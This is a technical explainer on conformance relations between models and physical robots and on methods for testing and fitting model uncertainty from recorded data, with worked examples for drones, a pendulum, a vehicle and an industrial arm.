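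This also happens with models fitted to data. Lützow and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, with 5% more mass than the model assumed. They fitted the model's uncertainty to 200 test cases and repeated the experiment 50 times with new data. Models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the unseen traces. Models fitted for trace conformance reproduced 97% of them, and their reachable sets were about 1% wider. Models fitted for simulation conformance reproduced nearly all of them, but with sets 67% wider.

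Lützow and Althoff argued earlier that reachset conformance allows simpler models and smaller uncertainties. For this quadrotor, it reduced the uncertainty only negligibly compared with trace conformance, so there was little reason to use the weaker relation. Simulation conformance required much more uncertainty, probably because the model has to reproduce every small change in the measured speeds and pitch as well as the positions, and the disturbances this requires add up over the run.

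### Why the model must allow everything the machine does

All three relations require the model to allow everything the machine does, and they let it allow more. Suppose a model puts a drone between 6.0 and 6.5 m along a line after two seconds, while the real drone can be anywhere between 5.9 and 6.6 m. A proof based on the model would show that the drone stays short of 6.55 m, which is false because the real drone can reach 6.6 m. If the ranges were swapped, anything proved about every position in the model's range would also hold for the real drone.

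*Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) introduced reachset conformance for this purpose. *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Rausch and Althoff, 2022) later proved that it is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer from the model to the machine. A safety property here is a set of forbidden outputs for each time. If the machine's reachable set lies inside the model's, the machine avoids every forbidden set that the model avoids. Conversely, suppose every safety property transfers, and let the forbidden set be everything outside the model's reachable set. The model avoids this set by definition, so the machine must avoid it too, which means that all the machine's outputs lie inside the model's reachable set.

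Reachset conformance is therefore enough for collision avoidance. If none of the positions the model allows at a given time overlaps an obstacle, the robot can't collide with it then, whichever run brought the robot to its position. If the obstacle never moves, the time doesn't matter either, so it is enough to use a weaker version that compares the sets of all outputs that can ever be reached.

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, make a related argument for robots with many dimensions but few outputs that matter. Simulation conformance would tie the model to the robot's internal states, whereas reachset conformance lets the engineer choose any internal structure that gives the right outputs. Reachset conformance preserves fewer properties, but they call this only a supposed disadvantage because many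 verification problems are about reachable sets. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, apply the relation to robots that make contact with objects, where the dynamics can change abruptly.

The opposite inclusion, in which the machine can do everything the model does, is useful for finding faults, because if the model can crash, so can the machine. But the machine may also crash in ways the model can't, so this inclusion can't show that the machine is safe. A model fitted in the usual way, by minimising its average error, generally satisfies neither inclusion.

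The guarantee also holds only for inputs that the model covers. If the model covers pitch commands of up to 20° and the policy outputs a 30° command, conformance does not guarantee how the drone will behave.

### When the policy reacts to the outputs

Test cases have a drawback for learned policies, because a test case fixes the system's inputs in advance, while a policy chooses them as it runs, based on what it observes.

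Suppose the pendulum's policy applies full torque if the angle changes sign between the first and second steps, and no torque otherwise. In the model the angle never changes sign, so a proof about the model with this policy never has to cover full torque. The machine that can swing from 2° to −2° passes the reachset check for every fixed sequence of torques, but under this policy it can receive full torque and hit its end stop.

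Trace conformance prevents this if the policy observes only the outputs that were compared. Given the same inputs, the model can then produce any output sequence that the machine can, so the proof already covers the policy's response to it.

Another solution is to put the policy and the inner-loop controller inside both systems and compare the results. The input in a test case is then something that doesn't depend on the outputs, such as a path to follow. Roehm and colleagues model a real car this way, including the controller that keeps it on its path. With this setup, reachset conformance is sufficient, but the recordings apply to one particular controller, so an engineer who retrains the policy has to collect new ones.

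A third possibility is to verify one short, fixed plan at a time, in which case the inputs really are known in advance.

### Matching to within a margin

Requiring the model to reproduce the machine's outputs exactly can be too strict, particularly when the model has no uncertainty of its own. In papers published between 2005 and 2009, Girard and Pappas developed a version that allows some error. As Rausch and Oehlerking define it, a model ε-approximately simulates a machine if their states can be related so that, from any related pair, every trace of the machine has a matching trace of the model that keeps the states related and the outputs within ε of each other. With ε = 0, this is the ordinary simulation relation.

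The safety property has to be stricter for the model than for the drone, to allow for the error between them. Suppose their outputs can differ by 0.2 m and the drone's centre has to stay short of 8.75 m to keep its arms off the wall. The model then has to stay short of 8.55 m, because the drone may be up to 0.2 m further along.

The margin can take up most of the free space in tight places. A robot 0.5 m wide in a corridor 1 m wide has 0.5 m of room for its centre. A 0.2 m margin on each side leaves 0.1 m.

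A simple case shows where a figure like 0.2 m might come from. Let q be the model's position along a line and p the robot's. The model moves at exactly the commanded speed v. The robot's inner-loop controller adds a correction towards the model's position, while wind and slipping add a disturbance d of at most 0.1 m/s:

- model: dq/dt = v
- robot: dp/dt = v + 0.5 · (q − p) + d

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the gap e = p − q changes at the rate −0.5 · e + d. When the gap is 0.2 m, the correction reduces it by 0.1 m/s and the disturbance can increase it by at most 0.1 m/s. So a gap that starts at 0.2 m or less never grows beyond 0.2 m, whatever speed the policy commands.

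For more complicated systems, the proof uses a simulation function, which assigns a number to each pair of states. The number must be at least as large as the distance between the outputs, and must not increase as the two systems move along matching traces. If the number starts at 0.2 or less, the outputs stay within 0.2 of each other forever. Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable, work similarly.

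Finding a simulation function requires the equations of both systems, so the method suits comparisons between a simplified model and a detailed one. Someone still has to connect the detailed model to the physical machine. Rausch and Oehlerking add that a failed search doesn't produce a counterexample, so the engineer learns little about what went wrong.

A fixed margin also handles delays badly. If a robot follows the model's path at 2 m/s but 0.3 seconds late, the outputs differ by 0.6 m, even though the robot visits the same places. Abbas and Fainekos (2015), in *Towards composition of conformant systems*, use a relation that allows an error τ in time as well as an error ε in the output. The delay is harmless near a fixed wall but not near a door that closes at a certain time, where the requirement has to change in time as well as space. In an example from Rausch and Oehlerking, the model's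 speed stays above 10 from time 1 to time 3, which shows only that the machine's speed stays above 10 − ε from time 1 + τ to time 3 − τ.

Bisimulation requires the matching to work in both directions at once, so that each system can imitate the other. In the approximate version, the outputs again have to stay within ε. Claims about what remains possible, such as "wherever the robot is, it can still get back to its charger", need bisimulation because a model that allows more than the machine does might include a route to the charger that the real robot can't take.

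Identical output traces aren't enough to support such claims. Rausch and Oehlerking describe two oscillating systems whose output can swing up or down each time it returns to zero. In one, the direction of the next swing is fixed before the output reaches zero, and in the other only when it gets there. Both systems produce the same traces, but only the second passes through states from which the output can still swing either way.

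### Models that allow too much

A model that allows any output at any time satisfies reachset and trace conformance for every machine, even though it contains no information. This seems to be a serious objection to the approach.

A safety argument requires both conformance and a proof that the model itself is safe. A model that allows every behavior conforms, but it can't be proven safe because it also allows a drone to be inside a wall. Roehm and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. As the model's uncertainty shrinks, the reachable set eventually stops overlapping the forbidden region, and the model becomes useful for a proof. If the uncertainty shrinks too far, the set no longer contains everything the machine does.

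The earlier drone started at most 5.2 m along, moving at no more than 1.1 m/s towards the wall at 9 m. Suppose its centre must stay short of the wall for two seconds, and the model allows disturbances that speed it up by at most b m/s². The furthest it can get is 5.2 + 1.1 × 2 + ½ · b · 2², or 7.4 + 2b metres, so the requirement holds in the model only if b is below 0.8. If the real disturbances go up to 0.3, any value of b from 0.3 up to just under 0.8 gives a valid argument. A value of 0.2 leaves out some of the real disturbances, so the proof wouldn't apply to the real drone. With a value of 1.0, the modelled drone could reach the wall, so there would be no proof.

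Roehm and colleagues call a model optimal if it has just enough uncertainty to conform. Such a model leaves the most freedom for verification, but if the 0.3 comes from recordings, a single stronger gust will mean the model no longer conforms. For this requirement, 0.5 works just as well and leaves a margin. A tighter model may, however, let the policy fly faster or closer to the wall. Rausch and Oehlerking likewise describe a trade-off between how robustly a model conforms and how useful it is, and say that the best choice depends on what the model is for.

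Sometimes no value of b works. If the real disturbances go up to 0.9, every conformant model of this form allows the drone to hit the wall. One option is to restrict the operating conditions. Capping the starting speed at 0.8 m/s, for example, raises the limit on b to 1.1. Another is to change the abstraction map so that it keeps more of the state. If much of the "disturbance" comes from the time the drone takes to tilt, a model that includes the pitch angle can predict that part, and the uncertainty set only has to cover the rest.

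### From requirement to data

None of the relations above by itself transfers a violation probability or a cost limit from the model to the physical system, because they compare what can happen, not how often it happens. For example, a model might include the same gusts that the drone can meet, but the drone might meet the worst ones ten times as often as in the model.

Lützow and colleagues mention approximate probabilistic bisimulations, which limit the mismatch between the transition probabilities of two systems. If the probability of any event at each step differs by at most η between the model and the machine, the probability of a violation within T steps differs by at most T · η. With 200 steps and η = 0.0001, a violation probability of 0.01 in the model becomes at most 0.03 on the machine. For a simplified model, the limit has to hold from every full state that shares the same abstract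 state, which is hard to achieve when the robot is about to fall over in one of those states.

The table assumes a model whose reachable sets someone can compute or enclose, and recordings that include the intended starting states and inputs.

| Safety requirement | Relation to establish | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of forbidden regions while following inputs fixed in advance | Reachset conformance | Recorded outputs |
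| Stay out of forbidden regions under a policy that reacts to the outputs | Trace conformance, or reachset conformance with the policy inside the model | Recorded outputs, including everything the policy observes; for the second option, recordings made with that policy |
| Do things in a certain order or within a certain time | Trace conformance | Recorded outputs over whole runs |
| Keep a quantity that isn't among the outputs within limits | Simulation conformance | Measured states at every step |
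| Stay out of forbidden regions when the model is known to be off by at most ε | Approximate simulation, with the safe region shrunk by ε | Equations of both systems, and evidence that the detailed one describes the machine |
| Always be able to do something, such as return to the charger | Bisimulation | Equations of both systems, and evidence that the detailed one describes the machine |
| Keep a violation probability or expected cost below a limit | Approximate probabilistic bisimulation | Limits on the difference in transition probabilities, from every full state |

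## Testing the model against recorded data

Having chosen a conformance relation, an engineer should try to refute it with recordings from the machine. For reachset conformance, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose test cases from across the operating conditions in the safety claim.
2. Run each test case on the machine, more than once if possible, and record the outputs and their times.
3. Compute the model's reachable set at each of those times, using the same intended starting state and inputs.
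4. Check that every measurement lies inside the set for its time. One measurement outside is enough to fail the run.

The test cases don't have to be dangerous. If a drone brakes in the middle of an empty hall and travels further than the model allows, the engineer finds this out without the drone hitting a wall.

### Two runs checked by hand

Suppose a model treats a drone as a point on a line. It accelerates as the controller commands, plus or minus a disturbance of at most 0.4 m/s², and the position sensor is wrong by at most 2 cm. If the drone starts at 0 with speed v and the commanded acceleration is a, the model puts the measured position after t seconds at

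v·t + ½·a·t², plus or minus (½ · 0.4 · t² + 0.02) metres.

The test cases use invented measurements. In the first, the drone coasts at 1 m/s. In the second, it starts at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s².

| Test case | Time (s) | Model's interval (m) | Measured (m) | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting | 0.5 | 0.430 to 0.570 | 0.510 | Yes |
| Coasting | 1.0 | 0.780 to 1.220 | 1.040 | Yes |
| Coasting | 1.5 | 1.030 to 1.970 | 1.550 | Yes |
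| Braking | 0.5 | 0.805 to 0.945 | 0.955 | **No** |
| Braking | 1.0 | 1.280 to 1.720 | 1.680 | Yes |
| Braking | 1.5 | 1.405 to 2.345 | 2.155 | Yes |

In the braking run, only the first measured position falls outside the model's interval, by 1 cm, but that is enough to make the model not reachset conformant. The braking positions match a drone that takes 0.2 seconds to tilt and then brakes exactly as commanded. The coasting run can't reveal this delay because the drone never has to tilt. After one second of braking, the interval is wide enough to include the delayed drone's position, so the model would have passed if positions had been recorded only once per second.

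Raising the disturbance limit to 0.48 m/s² would be just enough to cover the failed measurement. But if the same drone braked at 2 m/s², the limit would have to be 1.12 m/s² to cover its position at 0.5 seconds. An error that grows with the command usually means the model omits something, in this case the drone's pitch.

The choice of software also matters, because programs over-approximate the reachable set by different amounts. Suppose the program used for the test gives an upper limit of 0.97 m at 0.5 seconds, and the one used for the safety proof gives 0.945 m. The measurement of 0.955 m then passes the test, even though it is above the limit used in the proof. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the proof to use the same algorithm as the test, or one that gives larger sets.

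Trace conformance is harder to check because a single choice of starting state and disturbances has to reproduce the whole run. For nonlinear models, Lützow and colleagues search for such a choice numerically, and the search can miss one that exists. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence against the model than a measurement outside its reachable set.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Recorded data can refute a model's conformance to the physical system but cannot prove it, because a run that was not recorded may still fail the conformance test. If 3% of runs would fail, 100 randomly chosen runs still have about a 5% chance of all passing (0.97¹⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that the model was fixed before the recordings were made. A model fitted to the same recordings needs a different bound.

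A measurement outside a model's reachable set is evidence against the model only if the measurement is accurate. Lützow and Althoff tested a model of EDGAR, an automated road vehicle, on 304 test cases they had not used to fit it. The reachable sets contained 98.9% of the measurements. In the failure they show, the measured speed was only marginally outside the set.

That is a percentage of measurements, but safety claims are usually about whole runs. Each run had ten time steps, and about 33 of the 3,040 measurements were outside. If each of those came from a different run, 11% of the runs failed, but if they were bunched together, as few as 1% could have failed.

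The model fitted all the measurements only when Lützow and Althoff tripled its uncertainty. They attribute this to outliers and suggest removing them from the data. Removing an outlier is reasonable if it came from a satellite-positioning error, but a real skid also produces one. Before deleting an outlier, an engineer should check whether a second sensor recorded the same movement.

### Allowing small errors in time and value

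For models with no uncertainty of their own, *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) measures how far the machine's trace is from the model's. Two traces are (τ, ε)-close if every point on each trace has a partner on the other less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. If the system switches between modes, such as a foot in the air and a foot on the ground, the two points must also come after the same number of switches.

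Suppose a walking robot's foot should touch the ground at 0.400 seconds and carry 50 N from then on, but it lands 20 ms late. At 0.410 seconds, the model predicts 50 N and the robot measures 0 N. A tolerance on force alone would have to exceed 50 N to accept this difference, so it would also accept a foot that never lands. Combining a time tolerance of τ = 25 ms with a force tolerance of ε = 3 N accepts the late landing but still rejects a foot that never lands.

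The comparison has to run in both directions. Suppose the foot lands on time but later bounces off the ground for 5 ms. If we ignore the count of switches, every point on the model's trace still has a partner on the robot's trace, because the robot measures 50 N just before and just after the bounce. But the robot's measurements of 0 N during the bounce have no partner on the model's trace.

To find the smallest ε for a given τ, take each point, find the closest value on the other trace within the time window, and then take the largest of these differences over all points on both traces. (The formula printed in the paper has the minimum and maximum the other way round, which contradicts its definition.)

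Abbas and colleagues don't just test the implementation against its safety requirements, because parts of a specification often exist only in plain language and much of a complex system's behavior has no specification at all. Comparing the implementation with a trusted model can catch a strange movement that no written requirement forbids.

### Searching for the worst disagreement

Random test cases can easily miss the inputs on which a model is worst. Abbas and colleagues give both systems the same input and compute a robustness value, which is positive if the traces are close enough and negative if they aren't. For closeness in value, the robustness is ε minus the largest difference, found as above. Their program, S-TaLiRo, searches for the input with the lowest robustness and stops if it finds a negative value. It uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts an input with higher robustness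 so that the search doesn't get stuck at a local minimum. Repeating the search with different values of ε narrows down the smallest tolerance that the two systems meet.

Abbas and colleagues first compared two versions of a fuel controller, one using lookup tables and the other using polynomials instead. With τ = 0.01, the smallest ε was about 0.72. The polynomials differed from the tables by a relative error of at most 0.41, but they did not expect the output error to be the same. The fuel traces repeatedly separated and came back together, so comparing them at only a few times could have missed the largest differences.

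In another experiment, they altered a navigation benchmark in 15 ways and allowed each altered version to be in a different mode from the original for at most half a second at a time. They ran 20 searches of up to 500 tests on each version and found violations in 12 of the 15. When they moved the vertical boundaries at which the system switches modes, every search found a violation on its first test, but no search found one when they moved the horizontal boundaries.

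Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that horizontal changes of this size cannot affect conformance is too strong. Twenty failed searches are much better evidence for it than one, but they don't prove it. For one version with altered dynamics, 13 searches found a violation and 7 found nothing, so a search of 500 tests can miss a disagreement that exists.

All these comparisons were between simulations. On a physical robot, 500 tests of 20 seconds each would take almost three hours, not counting resets. The robot would also respond slightly differently each time, so a worse result from a new input could be due to chance.

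### Comparing systems that behave randomly

When the same input can produce different traces, the distance between the model's trace and the machine's is also random. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, call two systems (ε, δ)-conformant if

P(distance between their traces ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The distance might be the largest difference at any time during the run. Suppose the model keeps a clearance of at least c with probability 1 − δ′, and changing a trace by ε changes its clearance by at most ε. Then:

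P(machine's clearance ≥ c − ε) ≥ 1 − δ − δ′

This can go wrong if the model's clearance is too small or the traces are too far apart, and the proof adds the probabilities of these two failures. If the model keeps 0.5 m of clearance with probability 0.97, and the traces stay within 0.2 m of each other with probability 0.98, the machine keeps at least 0.3 m with probability 0.95.

Qin and colleagues estimate ε with conformal prediction, which doesn't assume any particular distribution of the distances. The engineer runs both systems n times, sorts the n distances from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For δ = 0.05 and 99 pairs of runs, that is the 95th distance. At the same δ, the method gives no finite bound with fewer than 19 pairs. The pairs must be independent, and future runs must come from the same distribution.

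A bound of this kind says nothing about how far apart the traces are in the remaining 5% of runs. For this, Qin and colleagues define a non-conformance risk, R(distance), and treat the systems as at risk of non-conformance if it exceeds a threshold r. One choice for R is the conditional value-at-risk, which is roughly the average distance in the worst 5% of runs. If the risk is at most r, then:

R(−machine's clearance) ≤ R(−model's clearance) + r

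This inequality requires R to be subadditive, which means that the risk of a sum can't exceed the sum of the risks. Conditional value-at-risk is a safer choice here than plain value-at-risk, the level that 95% of runs stay below. Plain value-at-risk isn't subadditive in general, although Qin and colleagues say that it also qualifies. For example, if two independent losses each occur in 4% of runs, the 95% level is zero for each, but nearly 8% of runs have at least one loss, so the 95% level of their sum is above zero.

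Their experiment with a simple simulated vehicle shows how weak the transferred guarantee can be. They compared the vehicle under two controllers, using 3,000 pairs of runs and δ = δ′ = 0.05. The first controller met its requirement with a margin of 0.30, and the distance bound was 0.71, so they could guarantee only a margin of −0.41 for the second. A negative margin allows a violation, so this guarantee was useless, although the second controller achieved a margin of 0.11.

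Part of the problem is that this distance penalises randomness even when the model is perfect. Suppose a robot drifts 0.3 m left or right with equal probability, and the model does the same. In half of all pairs, the two drift in opposite directions and end up 0.6 m apart.

*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) compares probabilities instead of traces. Two systems conform if, for every requirement in a chosen family, their probabilities of meeting it differ by less than c. The family might be "reach the target region within t seconds" for every t. To test this family, the engineer plots the fraction of each system's runs that have reached the target by each time, and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The engineer keeps adding runs until they show with enough statistical confidence whether the gap is above or below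 c. If it is below c, the machine's probability of violating any one of these requirements is less than c above the model's.

The conformance test compared how long the air-fuel ratio took to settle in a detailed and a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain. The models' developers had presented the simplified model as representative of the detailed one. Between 8 and 39 samples were enough to reject conformance, even with c = 0.4. The gap was close to 1, because the ratio settled later in nearly every run of the detailed model than in the runs of the simplified one.

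Two systems can pass the conformance test and still behave quite differently. Wang and colleagues also compared a conventional lane-keeping controller with neural networks trained to imitate it. A network with 45 neurons per layer conformed at c = 0.4 but not at c = 0.25, so the chance of settling by a given time could differ by more than 25 percentage points. The stated confidence is also somewhat too high, because it assumes a fixed number of runs, while the test checks the result repeatedly and stops once the confidence is high enough. This hardly matters when the gap is near 1, but it could matter when the gap is close to c.

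An engineer who can run the machine often enough for this test can also estimate its violation probability directly, so the test is mainly useful for deciding whether to trust the model on related questions.

### Making recordings that support the claim

The statistical methods above assume that the recordings resemble later use. Lützow and colleagues point out that when engineers design test cases to excite the machine particularly well, any resulting probability applies to those tests, not to normal operation. Such tests can still refute a model, but estimating a probability for normal operation requires a separate set of test cases drawn as they will occur in use. It also helps to plot each run's distance from failure against speed, load and battery charge. Failures that bunch at one edge suggest that the operating range is too wide for the model, and empty regions show conditions nobody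 has tested.

As the NAO example showed, recordings also depend on the policy that produced them. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats the runs of each policy as a separate distribution. Even using the recordings to improve safety can make them out of date. If an engineer measures the model's error under one policy and uses that measurement to build a more cautious controller, the new controller produces different runs. The sign that the recordings are out of date is that the model passes on them but fails on the first runs of the new policy.

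Recent methods correct for a limited shift between the recorded data and the conditions of use. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses a result from Barber and colleagues (2023) that applies when the probability of any event differs by at most δ between the two. To cover 95% of later runs when δ is 0.03, one sets the error bound at the value that 98% of the recorded runs stay below. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) makes a similar correction for other measures of the shift.

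δ is hard to know. In the case studies of *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), the shift was much larger than the correction allowed, and coverage missed the 90% target in nearly all cases. The shift was too large even for new data meant to resemble the recordings. Recording new data under the policy to be deployed is therefore better than applying a correction to old recordings.

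Clock errors are easier to recognise. If the camera system's clock is 10 ms off, a drone flying at 2 m/s appears 2 cm from its true position. The error grows with speed, changes sign when the drone turns back, and disappears when it hovers. If the clock drifts, the error is larger at the end of a run than at the start. It is better to align the sensors with each other, by moving the machine by hand with its motors off, than to shift the recording until it fits the model. Shifting the recording can erase a real delay, such as the 0.2 seconds that made the braking run fail.

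Filtering can hide the events that matter most. A 100 ms moving average reduces a 20 ms spike of 50 N to 10 N. Lützow and colleagues smoothed the recorded angles, speeds and torques of a KUKA industrial arm and kept ten samples per second. They state that their guarantees refer to the filtered signals. If a model passes comfortably on filtered data and fails on raw data, either the sensor is noisy or the filter is hiding real movement. Some filters also use later samples, which can make a machine appear to move before it receives the command.

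An error in the starting state looks like a disturbance that pushes the machine steadily off course. Lützow and Althoff calculated EDGAR's initial heading from its first two measured positions. If a car moves 1 m between two measurements and one of them is 10 cm too far to the side, the calculated heading is wrong by about 6°, and the predicted position is 2 m off after 20 m. The prediction error grows from the first step, even on a straight road, and its direction varies from run to run. The model must allow for this error unless the starting state is known accurately, which Lützow and colleagues assumed for the KUKA arm.

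Finally, the engineer should set aside whole runs for testing instead of scattered pieces. Neighbouring pieces share motor temperature, load and sensor calibration, so a model fitted to one will probably do well on the next. Lützow and colleagues reserved two of the KUKA arm's trajectories for estimating friction and drew half-second windows at random from runs of the other 34. A probability calculated from these windows applies to new windows from the same 34 trajectories, but the arm may do worse on a 35th. If a model does well on held-out windows but badly on a run from another day, the windows were too similar to the data used to fit it.

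## Enlarging the model's uncertainty until it covers the data

When a recording falls outside a model's reachable set, an engineer can improve the equations or allow the model more uncertainty. Allowing more uncertainty is the quicker fix, and the only one when nobody knows which equation would describe the remaining error. For the braking drone, raising the disturbance limit from 0.4 to 0.48 m/s² would have covered the failed measurement. But most models have several sources of uncertainty, such as gusts, sensor noise and errors in the starting state, and enlarging any one of them might cover the same recording. Reachset-conformant identification calculates how much to enlarge each source so that the reachable sets contain every measurement and are otherwise as small as possible.

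### From robot arms to ConfID

Liu and colleagues did this for a Schunk arm with six joints. They modelled each joint as a linear system with unknown disturbances to its speed and acceleration, and an unknown error in its measured position. In a linear system, disturbances widen the reachable set by the same amount whatever the inputs are, so Liu and colleagues could subtract the predicted position from every measured one and look for a single set per time step that contained all the leftover errors. They chose the disturbance limits by minimising the width of this set, which is a weighted sum of those limits, subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear program, and solving it took seconds even with 497,880 test cases per joint.

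Liu and colleagues drew those test cases from only 33 minutes of motion by starting a new one at every sample, 4 ms apart. Neighbouring test cases are therefore almost identical. This overlap does no harm when finding the limits, but it means the test cases are not equivalent to half a million independent trials.

The limits depended heavily on which effects the model included. When it included only the joint's own motion, the limit on the first joint's acceleration disturbance was 2.2 rad/s². Adding the communication delays and the filter that estimates the joint's speed reduced the limit to 0.76 rad/s².

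Lützow and Althoff extended the method to nonlinear models and to uncertainties that aren't simply added to the state, such as an uncertain factor that multiplies a speed. They also changed how the program checks that a set contains a measurement. The older check lists every face of the set, and the number of faces grows very quickly with the set's dimension. The newer check searches for a combination of disturbances that reproduces the measurement. On a simulated chain of three water tanks with 40 time steps, the newer check took 1.6 seconds, while the older one took more than ten minutes.

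They gave no guarantee for new data, however. The reachable sets of their EDGAR model contained 98.9% of the held-out measurements when they used the known values of the wheelbase and two other constants, but only 93.6% when they fitted those constants too. Fitting the recordings more closely probably left the sets with less margin for new measurements.

ConfID, a later method by Lützow and colleagues, adds such a guarantee. It can also establish trace or simulation conformance with the same procedure.

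### The procedure

1. Fix a nominal model, which predicts one run for each test case. It can come from physics or from ordinary fitting, and ConfID never changes it.
2. Choose where uncertainty can enter, and give each source a scaling factor that sets its size. The pendulum has five: the starting angle, the starting speed, the torque, the disturbance to the angle and the sensor noise.
3. Linearise the model around the predicted run of each test case. The effect of each uncertainty on each output is then a fixed number.
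4. Solve a linear program for the smallest scaling factors that explain every recording.
5. If the proof will use the original nonlinear model, add enough uncertainty to make up for the linearisation.

The linear program in step 4 is:

minimise γ · α, subject to |β| ≤ α and (measured − predicted) = M · β for every recording

Here α lists the scaling factors, β lists the disturbances that would explain one recording, and M holds the numbers from step 3. The weights γ measure how much each source widens the reachable sets, so the program avoids those that widen them a lot. The constraint |β| ≤ α applies at every time step.

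For some recordings, no scaling factors are large enough. Suppose the pendulum's model has no disturbance to the angle, so the next angle is exactly the current angle plus speed times Δt. If a measured pair of states breaks this rule, the model can't reproduce it with any scaling factors, and the program for simulation conformance has no solution. The engineer then knows that the model needs another source of uncertainty or a different equation.

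### A robot on a line, worked by hand

Suppose a small robot should move 50 cm along a line in each of two steps. Its wheels can slip by up to a cm in each step, and its position sensor can be wrong by up to b cm. Three invented recordings give these differences between the measured and predicted positions:

| Recording | After step 1 (cm) | After step 2 (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 2.5 | −3.5 |
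| C | −1.0 | 1.0 |

After one step, the difference can be up to a + b in either direction. After two, it can be up to 2a + b, because the slips add up but each measurement has only one sensor error. For reachset conformance, the limits must therefore satisfy:

- a + b ≥ 3.5
- 2a + b ≥ 6

The program minimises the sum of the two widths, 3a + 2b. This can't be less than 3.5 + 6 = 9.5, and a = 2.5 with b = 1 gives exactly that.

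These limits can't reproduce recording B as a single run. The difference changes by 6 cm between its two measurements, but one slip of 2.5 cm and two opposite sensor errors of 1 cm account for only 4.5 cm. Trace conformance therefore adds a third condition, a + 2b ≥ 6, and the best limits become a = 2 and b = 2. Slips of 0.5 and −2 cm with sensor errors of 2 and −2 cm now reproduce recording B exactly. The widths add up to 10 instead of 9.5, so the stronger relation requires about 5% more total width.

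The engineer could delete recording C and get the same limits, but deleting A or B would change them. The coverage bounds below depend on how many recordings would change the limits if deleted.

### Making up for the linearisation

The robot on a line is already linear, but most machines are not. A drone at tilt θ accelerates sideways at 9.81 × sin θ. Linearising around level flight replaces this with 9.81 × θ, with θ in radians. At 20 degrees, the linearised model gives 3.42 m/s² and the original model gives 3.36. If the tilt limit is 20 degrees and a recording includes an acceleration of 3.42 m/s², the linear program accepts the recording even though the original model can't reproduce it.

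ConfID computes a range that contains every possible linearisation error, reverses its sign, and adds it to the model's uncertainty. In the example, an extra disturbance of 0.07 m/s² is enough. An engineer can instead use the linearised model for the proof, since it already covers the recordings.

Lützow and colleagues tested the correction on the simulated quadrotor, with disturbances from a quarter to four times their usual size. The corrected models reproduced every recording used to fit them. Models fitted for reachset or trace conformance still reproduced about 95% without the correction, because disturbances over a whole run can account for most of the error. Simulation conformance requires a model to account for each step separately, and the uncorrected coverage of models fitted for it fell from about 90% with the smallest disturbances to 70% with the largest. For these models, the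 correction made the sets 7% to 30% wider.

### What the recordings guarantee about new runs

ConfID has two bounds on coverage, the probability that the fitted model also covers a new test case. With d scaling factors and n recorded traces, the first is:

expected coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1)

Suppose we record n + 1 runs, hide one at random, and fit the model to the rest. If the model doesn't cover the hidden run, including that run would have changed the fit. At most d of the n + 1 runs can change the fit in this way, as A and B did above, and each run is equally likely to be the hidden one. The probability that the model misses the hidden run is therefore at most d/(n + 1). For the robot on a line, with two scaling factors and three recordings, this guarantees an expected coverage of only 50%.

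This bound is an average over all the data sets that someone might have recorded, and an unlucky data set can give a worse model. The second bound deals with that. For any ε, the coverage is at least 1 − ε with a confidence of at least

1 − Σ (n choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The sum is the probability of fewer than d failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability ε. For the pendulum, with d = 5, 500 traces give a coverage of at least 95% with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 traces. The first bound gives an expected coverage of 99% with 500 traces, but this is an average over possible sets of traces, so it is a weaker guarantee for the model built from one particular set.

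Neither bound depends on how the disturbances are distributed or how accurate the nominal model is. An inaccurate model gets large uncertainty sets. However, the nominal model has to come from other data. If an engineer fits its parameters to the same traces, those parameters also count towards d.

Keeping d small therefore matters when data are scarce. With the EDGAR model's 16 scaling factors and 84 test cases, the first bound would guarantee only 81%, even if its other assumptions held. For the KUKA arm, a separate factor for each of the 24 torques, disturbances and sensor errors would have given 88% with 200 traces. Lützow and colleagues instead used one factor for each joint's sensor error and a single factor for all the disturbances to the state, and took the ratios between those disturbances from the two reserved trajectories. This reduced the number of factors to seven and raised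 the bound to 96.5%.

### How the fitted models performed

To check the bounds, Lützow and colleagues fitted 2,400 pendulum models to freshly simulated data and tested each on 1,000 new cases. At 99% confidence, up to 24 models could fall below the second bound, and only 5 did. The bounds were cautious because fewer recordings mattered than the theory allows. For reachset and trace conformance, an average of 2.2 to 2.7 recordings mattered, while the theory allows 5.

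The quadrotor results described earlier come from a comparison of three systems, with 200 traces for each fit and 50 repetitions. These are the results for trace conformance:

| System | Length of a test case | Scaling factors | Guaranteed expected coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (simulated) | 0.5 s | 5 | 97.5% | 98% |
| Planar quadrotor (simulated) | 0.5 s | 16 | 92.0% | 97% |
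| KUKA KR300 arm (recorded) | 0.5 s | 7 | 96.5% | 98% |

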